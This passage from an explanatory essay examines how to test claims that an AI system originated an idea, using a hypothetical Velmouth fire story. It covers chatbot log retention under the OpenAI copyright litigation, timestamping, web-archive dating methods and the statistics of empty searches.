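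The false positive rate may also be higher for ideas than for passages. In the experiment, a false positive was a human passage that happened to resemble a stored output. But chatbots often repeat well-known human ideas to people who ask about them. A search for such an idea will correctly find those answers, but they aren't evidence that the AI had the idea first. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting a search to a chosen period, so that a teacher can check only the weeks when students were writing an essay. A researcher could similarly search only the outputs that are older than the first known human statement. This doesn't work if that statement is undated, as some forum posts are, because the researcher can't tell which outputs to leave out.

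Reading the matches removes most of these errors. A reader can compare eighteen passages with a fixed description of the idea in less than an hour, so the example is mainly a warning against counting matches or trusting a match without reading it. For the same reason, a provider that reports a match should show the text.

### What a logged time proves

If the search has found the answer of 14 November 2023, the log's clock was right and nobody has altered the entry, then the answer existed on that date. Whether the logged time marks the answer's first word or its last hardly matters, because the magazine article came sixteen months later. A bigger risk is that the date belongs to the whole conversation. If the user opened the conversation in November 2023 but only got the clock story after returning to it in April 2025, the opening date would make the answer look seventeen months too old.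 The answer should therefore be dated by the time of the individual reply.

The logged time is the latest date on which an AI could have first told the clock story. Some AI system had told it by 14 November 2023, and the same chatbot or another may have told it earlier in a conversation that nobody has found. Finding such a conversation would not weaken a claim that the AI came first, because if the chatbot told the story before any person circulated it, an older answer would only move the AI's date earlier.

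The gaps in the log do matter to anyone arguing that a person came first. Suppose the forum post dates from September 2023, two months before the oldest answer in the log. The forum member may still have read the story in July, in a conversation that its user later deleted.

One provider's log also covers only part of what AI systems have said. Krishna and colleagues point out that a provider can search only its own models' outputs. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, leave no central record when people run them on their own computers. If a student got the clock story from such a model in the summer of 2023, the only trace may be on her laptop.

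### How long the records last

Retention depends on the provider, the type of account and the date. According to Krishna and colleagues, OpenAI was keeping ChatGPT conversations for at least 30 days in 2023, even when users had opted out of storage. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, reports a 30-day policy for outputs sent through the company's API, which lets other firms' software use its models. If the Velmouth user had asked his question through a history app built on the API, OpenAI's copy of the answer could have been deleted by Christmas 2023.

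The newspapers' copyright suit changed these rules for several months. At a conference in January 2025, Wang, the magistrate judge in the case, refused the publishers' request for wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May the company had still not said whether it would do either without an order. On 13 May she ordered it to preserve even the conversations that users had asked it to delete, but the order applied only from then on and could not recover anything already deleted. According to a footnote, OpenAI said its default policy had left a "fraction" of Free, Pro and Plus conversations unretained, and Wang observed that it had not explained how large a fraction.

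The obligation ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving outputs for accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named.

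The exception could decide the Velmouth case. If the user had asked his question from a house in Velmouth and deleted the conversation in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to set it aside at the time, but the stipulation no longer required the company to keep it. If he had asked from Boston and deleted the conversation on the same day, OpenAI would still have to keep the copy. Krishna and colleagues had thought that the need to detect AI text might justify temporarily overriding European users' deletion requests, but the stipulation between OpenAI and the publishers ended the requirement to keep European data.

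OpenAI says in its public statement on the lawsuit that it has restored users' right to delete new conversations. So when an answer is missing, it helps to find out which retention rule applied on the day somebody deleted it.

### What outsiders have seen of the logs

The publishers have obtained more of OpenAI's logs than most outsiders could hope to get. OpenAI says the *New York Times* once demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million, then fought over its release. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Wang rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the sample itself and hand over conversations from it, and that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered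 OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles.

A sample can show the publishers how often ChatGPT reproduces their journalism, but it is a poor way to find the first telling of one story. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the 20 million conversations are a very small part of the billions that OpenAI holds, and that they exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and those of business customers on the Enterprise plan. If there were 10 billion eligible conversations, each would have a 1 in 500 chance of being in the sample. If 100 users had heard the clock story, the sample would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one of those conversations, and any conversation it did contain would probably not be the earliest.

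The publishers also dispute the quality of the logs they received, and in July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) alleges that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, replaced millions of the logs the publishers had asked for, and redacted the sample so heavily that it was "unusable". These are one side's claims, but even careful redaction could ruin a search for the clock story if a program mistook "Velmouth" for a user's home address and removed it.

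The same motion shows how little an outsider may know about what a provider can search. Brittain reports for Reuters that OpenAI had told the court it lacked the tools to search its datasets and outputs. The publishers' motion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), claims that for two years the company hid its ability to do so, until the second deposition of its employee Vincent Monaco. According to a Ukrainian news report on the alleged testimony, Syzov's *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit began, and later added a "Bloom" filter that recorded repeated text in its outputs.

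An OpenAI spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" and said the newspapers were trying to invade the privacy of people with no part in the case, in a statement printed in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid as newspapers say ChatGPT was trained on stolen news* (2026). *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August the company told the court it had not violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search.

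Even if the publishers are right, OpenAI might not be able to find the clock story. A Bloom filter is a compact way to check whether an exact piece of text belongs to a known set. It can detect text a chatbot copied word for word from an article, but not an idea it retold in new words.

### Who should do the checking

The provider can search its log at will, but it may benefit from the result. A company that wants to advertise its model's originality has a reason to look hard for an early answer and publish only the successes, while a company accused of spreading a falsehood has a reason not to look. Krishna and colleagues list legal defense among the incentives for keeping a searchable store, since a provider could use it to prove its innocence in a lawsuit over malicious text. The same conflict of interest arises when Google DeepMind relies on its own logs, or OpenAI on its own account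 of its prompts, to support mathematical results. This conflict is a good reason to want the underlying records, though it does not show that a provider's account is false.

Users can supply some of the missing evidence. The Velmouth user may have saved the answer or emailed it to a friend that evening. If they emailed it, the email provider's record gives a date that the AI company doesn't control. A screenshot is weaker evidence because it is easy to fake.

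A user may also be in dispute with the provider. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a woman's claim that OpenAI had taken "frameworks" she developed while using its public tool and built them into its products. A judge dismissed the case in January 2026, before either side had to produce evidence, so the court examined no logs. He reasoned that by typing her ideas into the tool, she had shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them secret. Trade-secret law therefore treats the ideas as disclosed, but they were not in human circulation, because other people had no way of finding them. Lawyers may well ask for prompts and chat histories in similar cases in the future.

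Opening the logs to everybody would expose much of users' private lives. Stein accepted that users had privacy interests in the 20 million conversations, but found that Wang had adequately balanced those interests against the relevance of the documents (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). The conversations were anonymised and went to parties in a lawsuit. A historian curious about a fire has a much weaker claim to such material than they did.

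Krishna and colleagues propose several safeguards for a search service, such as admitting only trusted users, limiting the number of queries and answering only yes or no. A yes alone would be almost useless for establishing precedence, which requires the text, the time and the prompt (because the user may have supplied the idea). For a single idea, an independent examiner could instead run the search inside the provider's systems, read the matches and release only the relevant sentences with their dates. This would be better because it would expose far less than handing over millions of conversations, and the provider would not choose which results to show. The examiner would still depend on the provider for a complete log.

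### Timestamps from outside

A provider can make later tampering detectable without showing anyone its log. It computes a hash of each entry, which is a short string that a fixed method calculates from a text of any length. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and with a good method, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. The provider sends the hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the result. If the provider later discloses the entry, anyone can recompute the hash, compare it with the signed one, and confirm that the entry existed, exactly as shown, by the time on the timestamp.

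The provider can send one hash a day instead of millions by combining the day's hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until a single hash represents the whole log. To prove that one entry belonged to a day with 5 million outputs, it would show the entry and about 23 intermediate hashes, without revealing any other conversation. Each entry should include a random string, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short private message and test the guess against its hash. It should also contain both the prompt and the answer, so that the provider can't later show an impressive answer and change the question that led to it.

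The timestamp has to be made when the entry is written. If the Velmouth provider lodged a hash of its November 2023 entry today, the hash would show only that the entry existed today. A timestamp also can't show that an entry was truthful when the provider made it. An employee could in principle have written a false entry on 14 November 2023, although she would have needed to know the clock story herself and to guess that someone would one day care about it. If the provider has since deleted the entry, its hash is useless unless somebody has kept an exact copy, including the random string.

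A timestamp is not evidence of whether the idea was new. A valid timestamp from 14 November 2023 would not make it any less likely that someone had posted the same idea on a forum in 2015.

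## How human sources are dated

The third premise is that no person had circulated the idea before the output's logged date. Testing it requires dating the human texts, and few of them have a record as precise as a log entry. Most dates only set a limit. A text certainly existed by its latest possible date and cannot have existed before its earliest possible date.

In the Velmouth case, the chatbot told the clock story on 14 November 2023. A human text refutes the claim that the chatbot was first if its latest possible date is before that day, and doesn't affect the claim if its earliest possible date is after it. The forum post could currently fall on either side, because its earliest possible date is the day the forum opened, perhaps in 2009, and its latest is its first capture in February 2024. The posts around it might narrow that range. If the forum numbers its posts in order, and the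 posts on either side discuss the general election of December 2019, the author probably wrote hers at about the same time, unless she edited it later.

### Dates on the page and in its code

The date printed on a page may refer to the first publication or the latest revision, and some sites simply print the current date. A post marked 11/12/2023 dates from 12 November if the forum uses American dates and from 11 December if it uses British ones. If a chatbot gave its answer between those two days, the date format determines which came first. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) adds that some forums show only a month and a year, and that a time without a zone could be the server's, the crawler's or Greenwich time.

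Many sites also put machine-readable dates in a page's code. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), an article by the Wayback Machine's director Mark Graham, displays 3:24 pm on 17 February with no time zone. The code gives a publication time of 23:24 UTC, which is 3:24 pm on the US west coast, and a last modification an hour and a half earlier. Presumably somebody finished the draft and published it later. The publication time is the right one to use because a draft doesn't circulate. A program that always took the earliest date would be off by ninety minutes here, and could be off by months for a draft that waited longer.

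Careful projects keep the publisher's date separate from the date an archive captured the page. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) describes an effort to rebuild nearly three weeks of missing records in a global news database. The researchers fetched saved pages from Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine, read the publication date from each page's code, and accepted a page only if that date fell within the missing period. They did not use the capture date as a substitute. This method still relies on the publisher to give the correct date.

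When a browser or crawler requests a page, the web server's reply can include a "Last-Modified" time, which is meant to show when the page last changed. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found one in only about 17% of successful replies. He compared these times with the capture times for 7.4 million pages that Common Crawl had collected on two days in September 2023. The two were identical for 53% of the pages and within three seconds for 70%, because the server had assembled the page when the crawler asked for it. Such a time cannot show that a page is old. SalahEldeen and Nelson add that many servers are deliberately set to report recent changes so that search engines keep visiting.

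### Old dates above new text

A seemingly easy way to check for earlier human sources is to restrict a search engine's results to pages from before a chosen day. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well this works on 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, such as whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. For each question, they searched Google for pages from before the day it opened. A language model then checked the 38,879 pages returned for information from after that day.

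It found some in 33.2% of them. DuckDuckGo did about as badly, at 34.5%. The Google figure was 46.3% for questions that opened in 2021 and 26.6% for those that opened in 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change. The model matched people's scores for how much a page gave away on only 76.1% of 134 pages, counting the two lowest scores as one. The figures don't show how often Google's dates are wrong, since a page may really have appeared in 2017 and changed afterwards.

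A page can contain material newer than its printed date. A database of missile tests was dated 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches up to 2023. Another page held an unaltered article from 2016 next to a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. A third page gave 2020 as its last update but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. That statement sets the earliest possible date for the third page's text and overrides the printed date.

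Any of these could produce a false source for the clock story. A search for pages from before 14 November 2023 might return a 2016 article on the Velmouth fire that mentions the clocks only in a reader's comment posted last year.

### Comparing saved copies

The remedy is to read older copies of the same page. Suppose the Velmouth museum's web page about the fire is dated 12 May 2016 and tells the clock story, and an archive holds six copies of the page.

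| Date of copy | Does it tell the clock story? |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2016 | No |
| 19 January 2019 | No |
| 8 August 2021 | No |
| 27 September 2023 | No |
| 5 January 2024 | Yes |
| 11 April 2025 | Yes |

The museum evidently added the story between 27 September 2023 and 5 January 2024, more than seven years after the printed date. The chatbot gave its answer between those two dates, so it is unclear which came first. A copy of the page from another archive could settle this. The museum would be first if a copy from 20 October included the story, and the chatbot would be first if a copy from 1 December still lacked it.

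The date of a change to a page can be found without reading every saved copy. SalahEldeen and Nelson describe a method, published by Jatowt, Kawai and Tanaka in 2007, that checks the middle copy, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. SalahEldeen and Nelson used the same procedure to find when a link first appeared on a page. It took fewer than 15 steps for a CNN page with more than 23,000 saved copies, as expected, since 15 halvings can search 32,768 copies.

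The shortcut assumes that a passage stays on the page once added. If the museum posted the story in 2018, removed it in 2019 and restored it in 2023, the search could miss the 2018 version. A passage can also be missing because the crawler failed to save part of the page. Crawlers often miss comments, because many sites load them separately after the main text.

### Combining the clues

When a page has no reliable date of its own, other traces can stand in for it. SalahEldeen and Nelson built a program called Carbon Date that collected up to six of them for a web address:

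- the first time anyone shortened the address with the link service Bitly
- the first tweet that linked to it, according to the search service Topsy
- its first capture in a public web archive
- the date on which Google had crawled it
- the server's Last-Modified time
- the first appearance of a link to it on other pages.

The program then took the earliest, *t* = min(*t*₁, …, *t*₆). Nobody can tweet or archive a page that doesn't exist yet, so each clue gives a latest possible date for the page, and the earliest gives the tightest limit. But if one clue is wrongly early, perhaps because a server's clock was wrong or the address used to hold a different page, the rule will select that clue. The program rejected archive dates before 1995, which removes only the most obvious errors.

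SalahEldeen and Nelson tested a tool for dating web pages on 1,200 addresses with known dates, 100 from each of twelve sources, including CNN, YouTube and WordPress. The tool returned a date for 910 of them (about 76%) and the exact day for 393 (33%). Google's crawl date gave the closest date for 41% of the pages the tool could date, the first tweet for 26% and the first archive capture for 17%. Links from other pages gave the closest date for only three addresses.

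These results probably overstate the program's accuracy, at least for a case like the forum post. Most of the test pages came from popular sites, which people tweet about and archives visit often, and the test could include only pages whose dates were available by other means. Carbon Date also dates a web address rather than a particular sentence on the page, so it would return 2016 for the museum's page.

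Carbon Date lost one of its best clues when Topsy closed in 2015, but its method remained in use. *Towards identifying Source credibility on Information Leakage in Digital Gadget Market* (2024) used the same earliest-clue rule to find when leaks about new devices had first appeared online. A survey, *It's High Time* (2025), lists Carbon Date alongside programs that estimate a document's date from its text, which are useful when other information is missing or unreliable. Such an estimate is only probable, so it can't set a limit on the date as a capture can. Researchers now combine a date from the page's code with saved copies, and no single tool has replaced Carbon Date.

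### Journals, preprints and data repositories

A journal article may print the dates on which the journal received, accepted and published it. The received date shows that the authors had submitted some manuscript by then, but they may have added the idea later at a reviewer's request. Even if the manuscript contained the idea, only the editors and reviewers could read it. The idea enters circulation when the article appears, or earlier if the authors gave a public talk or posted a preprint, a version put online before a journal has accepted it. The date on a journal issue can differ by months from the day the article went online.

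Preprint servers such as arXiv usually keep every dated version of a paper. Suppose a historian posted a paper on the Velmouth fire in March 2022 and added the clocks in a third version in January 2024. Anyone who quoted the latest text but cited the first date would place the story twenty months before the chatbot's answer, when it actually appeared two months after. Reading the versions in order shows when the clocks were added, as comparing saved copies does for a web page.

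A paper's references can supply the earliest date it could have been finished. Thompson's paper cites a document that he retrieved on 25 February 2024, so he cannot have finished the published version before then. The conference where it appeared began on 21 May. Other references have retrieval dates from November 2023, so some of the text may be several months older.

Research data repositories use the same word for different events. *Metadata conflicts and their impact on DataCite metadata completeness* (2026) compares records from several of them. DataCite registers permanent identifiers for datasets, and its "created" date is the day a dataset's identifier record entered its system. An ISO record can instead give the day the dataset was published. If a repository published a dataset in 2005 and registered it in 2020, the DataCite date would be fifteen years late. The researchers had to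 leave one repository out of their analysis of dates because its records gave only years.

### Archived pages as legal evidence

Courts and patent offices have the most developed rules for what an archived page proves. In the United States, a party that relies on a page from the Wayback Machine normally has to show that the capture is genuine. The Internet Archive provides a standard affidavit in which an employee explains how the archive saves pages and how the address of each copy contains the time of capture. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court accepted archived pages after the archive's office manager had explained the system and compared the exhibits with the archive's own copies. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), another appeals court held that a judge could not accept an archived page as accurate without a witness of this kind.

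The affidavit also warns that the capture date applies to a page's main file, not its images. The Wayback Machine rebuilds a page from parts it may have saved on different days. This would matter if the forum member had posted a photograph of an old letter instead of typing the clock story.

Patent examiners face a question much like the one in premise 3. An invention is not new if the public could read about it before the relevant filing date, so examiners need to know when a document became accessible. The European Patent Office decides that date on the balance of probabilities. In decision T 286/10, one of its boards of appeal treated the Internet Archive's dates as reliable unless the other side gave a reason to doubt them. The US patent office instructs examiners in its manual not to rely on a web document as earlier work if it has no date and nothing else shows when it was posted.

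Much of this applies to claims about AI. A capture from before 14 November 2023 should count against the claim that the chatbot's output came first, unless somebody can explain why the archive's date is wrong. The American rule on undated documents is a poorer model, because an examiner has to reach a decision and needs a default, whereas a historian can leave the matter open. An undated forum post is still a reason for doubt. In mathematics, an archived web page preserved a proof sketch by Martin Hairer that bears on a dispute over AI-generated proofs.

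### Pages that a machine may have written

A secure date is of limited use if no person wrote the page. Suppose a tourism site published the clock story in June 2023, five months before the chatbot's answer, and an archive saved the page that month. The site's owner may have had a chatbot write the whole page and published it unread. In that case, the page doesn't refute the claim that an AI was first, and only moves the AI's date earlier, to June.

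Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how common AI-generated web pages have become. They drew about 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. Most websites have few links from other sites, so a simple random sample would have included few of the best-connected ones. The researchers therefore sorted sites into six levels by their position in the web's network of links, sampled from each level, and weighted the results to represent the whole crawl. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

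Two programs then looked for AI text. Pangram's open model, trained on labelled examples, scored every page. Binoculars, which flags text that language models find unusually predictable, scored only pages containing English. The researchers had set both to flag 1% of human-written test passages. On real web pages from before 2022, where almost any flag must be an error, the Pangram model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Site templates seem to have triggered many of these flags. The model detected about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text but only 36.3% of AI text in other languages.

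Knowing the error rates lets us correct the totals. If a detector correctly flags a share *d* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true share of AI pages is (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). For example, if it flagged 26.8% of English-only pages, the true share would be (0.268 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or 32.8%. Visokay and colleagues used a much more elaborate version that lets the error rates vary with the kind of page and carries the uncertainty through to the result.

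An estimated 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had generated or edited, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4%. Growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was 11.6% among the best-connected sites and 27.5% among the least-connected, which include those of small businesses and local organisations as well as personal sites. A Velmouth history site would most likely be in the least-connected group.

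The estimate is probably somewhat low, because the two detectors tend to miss the same AI pages and the correction does not account for this. It also covers every page in a crawl, including many from before ChatGPT, so the share among pages written since 2022 should be higher. But it counts text that a person wrote and an AI only polished as AI text, although this is still human circulation.

The tourism page's early date makes AI text less likely. The published growth rates imply that about 2% of pages contained AI text in February 2023, and perhaps 3% to 4% by that June. A page from 2026 deserves much more suspicion. A capture from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is better still, because little web text came from language models then. Some web text was already machine-produced, however. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found many machine-translated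 patents in a 2019 collection of web text, although the ideas in those patents were human.

Running a detector on the page would only partly settle whether a person or an AI wrote it. The table applies the Pangram model's error rates to 1,000 pages of each kind from August 2026.

| Kind of page | Pages with AI text | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
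| English only | 328 | 238 | 30 | 89% |
| English and another language | 202 | 146 | 227 | 39% |

About 12% of the English-only pages that the model did not flag would still contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues mention an October 2026 dispute in which the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector classed nearly all of it as AI-generated. The story's author denies using AI.

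### How much the archives cover

An archive search can find only pages that were saved. Dodge and colleagues looked up web addresses from C4, a collection of English text filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 release, and found that the Internet Archive had indexed about 65% of them. They used the date of first indexing to estimate when a page was written, but noted that it can be many months late. The 65% covers only pages that Common Crawl had found and C4's filter had kept, not the whole web, so it excludes any forum that neither Common Crawl nor the Internet Archive visited. An index entry also does not show that the saved copy contains a particular sentence.

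*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower figure for CommonPool, a collection of images and captions that also comes from Common Crawl. Of a million image addresses, 22.7% had an archive date, which shows only that the image existed by then. Archives can save a page without its pictures, so the gap between 65% and 22.7% doesn't mean that coverage fell between 2021 and 2024. An older study by SalahEldeen, Nelson and others put coverage between 16% and 79%, depending on the source of the addresses.

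Crawls that concentrate on one part of the web also miss many pages. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026), which used 26 crawls of German university websites from October 2012 to June 2025, cites estimates that a single crawl reaches about half of the pages it could have reached. One estimate comes from *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026), which infers coverage from the overlap between crawls. In the simplest form of this method, if two crawls of a site find 1,000 pages each and have 500 in common, the second crawl found half of the pages that the first had found. If the second crawl was equally likely to find any page, it found about half of all the pages on the site, so the site has about 2,000. Real crawlers follow links and tend to find the same well-connected pages, which increases the overlap and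 makes coverage look higher than it is.

Idahl and colleagues warn that "first observed" refers to when a source first appeared in the archive and does not establish when it was published. By their figures, 92.4% of the text from web pages in the February 2013 crawl was new to the archive, four months after the series began. The universities are unlikely to have rewritten nearly all their websites in that time. Many pages were older and the crawler had only just reached them, and others counted as new because a few words had changed. By June 2025 the share had fallen to 40.5%.

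A page's absence from one crawl is equally weak evidence of its age. Thompson notes that two Common Crawl releases, from 2019 and 2023, had less than 0.4% of their pages in common. The forum thread could therefore be older than the 2021 crawl, even if it is missing from that crawl and present in the 2024 one.

### Blocked and vanished pages

The Wayback Machine's coverage of recent news is getting worse. Some publishers have begun to block its crawlers because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it as training data. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) covers the spread of these blocks among local news sites in the United States. In January, Nieman Lab had counted 241 news sites with blocks in a database of 1,167. Nieman Lab reports that the number has kept rising, though the two counts used different samples and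 so don't measure the growth exactly. According to SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine*, 80% of the more than 340 sites belong to the owner of *USA Today*.

No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the archive. Graham has called the publishers' concerns understandable but unfounded, and the archive now limits bulk downloads. His Techdirt article names Reddit among the organisations that restrict access. Reddit's restriction is a serious loss for dating ideas, because people often try out an explanation or a joke in a forum long before it appears in print.

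A block of this kind stops new captures, so the missing captures are from the years since chatbots became common, when a dated human source would be most useful. A local newspaper is also the most likely place for a story like the one about the Velmouth clocks. The paper may keep its own archive for subscribers, but the publisher would supply the dates, and nobody outside could check whether an article had changed.

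Pages also disappear. SAN cites a 2024 Pew Research Center study, which found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer online ten years later. On 3 August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to download a sample of the pages and documents in their collection again. They succeeded for 19% of the web pages saved in February 2013 and 75% of those saved in June 2025. Some of the failures were pages that still exist but now block crawlers. Across all the crawls, the team could still download 36% of web pages, and only 5% had exactly the text the archive had saved.

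Anyone who searches in 2026 for the origin of the clock story will therefore find few old pages still online, and many of those will have changed. SalahEldeen and Nelson point out that a page can also vanish before any archive has captured it. If the forum had closed in January 2024, a month before its first capture, neither the post's text nor its date would have survived.

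## How missing and undated sources weaken a claim

Suppose someone has searched the crawls, archives and old newspapers for the clock story. Apart from the undated forum post, the oldest human telling they found is the magazine article of March 2025, sixteen months after the chatbot's answer. Premise 3 requires that no person had circulated the story before the chatbot told it, and the only evidence for that is that the search found no earlier dated telling.

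### What two dates can prove

Let *A* be the date an AI first told the story and *H* the date a person first circulated it. A searcher knows only *a* and *h*, the dates of the oldest AI and human tellings found so far. The first tellings cannot be later than these, so *A* ≤ *a* and *H* ≤ *h*.

The claim that the AI came first is *A* < *H*. This doesn't follow from *a* < *h*, because *h* is only the latest possible date for *H*. *H* could be any date up to March 2025, including one in 1868.

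Proving that the AI was first requires a date *e* before which no person can have circulated the story. If *e* is later than *a*, then *A* ≤ *a* < *e* ≤ *H*. Archives don't supply such a date, because a missing capture shows only that nobody saved the page. The clock story can't be older than the fire it explains, but that leaves 155 years in which a person could have told it before the chatbot did.

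Some ideas do have a useful *e*. Suppose a watchmaker announces a new wristwatch in March 2025, with one dial for railway time and one for local time. In January its designer, working in secret, had asked a chatbot for a nickname, and the chatbot suggested "the Velmouth alibi". If nobody outside the company knew of the watch before March, nobody could have circulated a nickname for it before then, so the January log entry proves that the AI was first. But *e* depends on when people could have known of the watch, which may be before the launch. If photographs had leaked in December, the log entry would no longer prove that the AI was first.

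An AI usually has no information about a product before the public does. If the chatbot had produced the nickname two days after the announcement, the log alone would not prove that the chatbot was first. But a person could have used the nickname earlier only during those two days, and two days of posts are much easier to search than 155 years of newspapers.

### What an empty search is worth

A common reply to arguments from an empty search is that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The history of this saying shows how the earliest known date of an idea can change. Many people credit it to the astronomers Martin Rees or Carl Sagan, and a 1971 NASA report names Rees. Goranson (2004), in *Absence od evidence is not evidence of absence (1969)* (the misprint is in the title), cited a 1969 book review with almost the same wording and warned that a Liverpool professor might have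 used the phrase earlier. Goranson (2010), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence (antedated to 1895)*, found the exact words on Google Books in a geology magazine published 74 years before the review. O'Toole (2014), in *Completing "absence of evidence..."*, added an 1891 issue of the *Live Stock Journal*, in which a writer distinguishes "absence of evidence" from "evidence of absence". Whether this counts as the same idea depends on how the idea is described.

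The saying probably predates 1895, since the article from that year credits it to Dugald Bell, a Scottish geologist. Matt Brewer reports in *Ancient plates and pirate anchors* that he searched Bell's published work and did not find it. He also points out that Bell himself argued from absence. In 1897 Bell rejected the theory that the sea had once covered Scotland, because it would have left beaches and wave-worn cliffs all over the country, and these were missing. His argument is consistent with the saying if absence counts as evidence only where we would expect to find something.

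Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that an older human source exists, and *d* the probability that the search would find it if it did. After an empty search, the probability that an older source exists is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

For example, if 100 of 200 claims that an AI was first have an older human source (*p* = 0.5), searches with *d* = 0.65 will find 65 of those sources and miss 35. Searches for the other 100 claims will also find nothing, because no older source exists. So 35 of the 135 empty searches, or 26%, will have missed an older source.

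| Chance of an older source before the search | After an empty search, *d* = 0.227 | *d* = 0.65 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 26% | 9% |
| 90% | 87% | 76% | 47% |

These values of *d* are only illustrations. The first two are the archive coverage figures for image addresses and web pages from the previous section, and the third is a round number. None of them measures the chance of finding an idea, which also depends on recognising it when it is worded differently.

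A searcher can estimate *d* with a trial. She collects 20 stories that people are known to have told in obscure places before 2023, and gives them to a colleague who doesn't know where they came from. If the colleague finds 13 of the 20 with the same search, *d* is about 65%. With so few stories, any value between about 41% and 85% is plausible. If the probability that a source exists was 50% before the search, the probability that a search that finds nothing has missed one could therefore be between 13% and 37%. The trial also overestimates *d*, because it can use only stories that somebody has already found.

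The starting value *p* is harder to estimate. The experts who looked for older sources behind model-written research documents confirmed one for 24% of the documents. That figure is a rough starting value for research proposals, but it is probably too low because the experts must have missed some sources. The clock story has no comparable figure. A historian who thinks people have already tried almost every explanation of a famous fire might start at 90%, and would still doubt that an explanation was new after quite a good search found no earlier source.

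At the other extreme, an essay on the website Edge gives the example of university registrars, who check transcripts to show that someone never took a degree. Their list is supposed to be complete, so *d* is close to 1, but nobody keeps such a list of explanations of the Velmouth fire.

In *Inference from absence*, Wallach (2019) describes how archaeologists often treat a lack of remains as good evidence that nobody lived at a site. He measures the strength of this evidence by how many times more likely a search is to find nothing if the site was uninhabited than if people lived there. This ratio is (1 − α*q*) / (1 − α), where α is the chance of detecting a trace that is present and *q* is the chance that an uninhabited site contains a stray trace from the period. With *q* = 0.1, a fossil hunt with α = 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.1, which is almost worthless as evidence, while a careful excavation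 with α = 0.8 gives nearly 5.

One of his examples is Et-Tell, a mound that most scholars took to be the biblical city of Ai. Excavations in the 1930s found remains from earlier and later periods, but essentially none from the centuries in which Joshua supposedly destroyed the city. This convinced many scholars that the battle had not happened, and another excavation thirty years later confirmed the result. The argument is strong because a town leaves thousands of pieces of pottery, so diggers who miss one will find others, whereas a person who tells a story once may leave only a single sentence as evidence.

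### Common talk and a single remark

A search that finds nothing is much better evidence against wide circulation than against one obscure statement. If people left *k* independent traces of the clock story and the search finds each with probability *c*, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*. The table uses *c* = 5% and starts from an even chance that *k* older tellings exist.

| Number of older tellings | Chance of finding at least one | Chance that they exist after an empty search |
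|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 50 | 92% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | under 1% |

A search that is poor at finding any particular telling of a story can still rule out that everybody in Velmouth was telling it, but it hardly affects the chance that one person wrote it in a letter to the newspaper.

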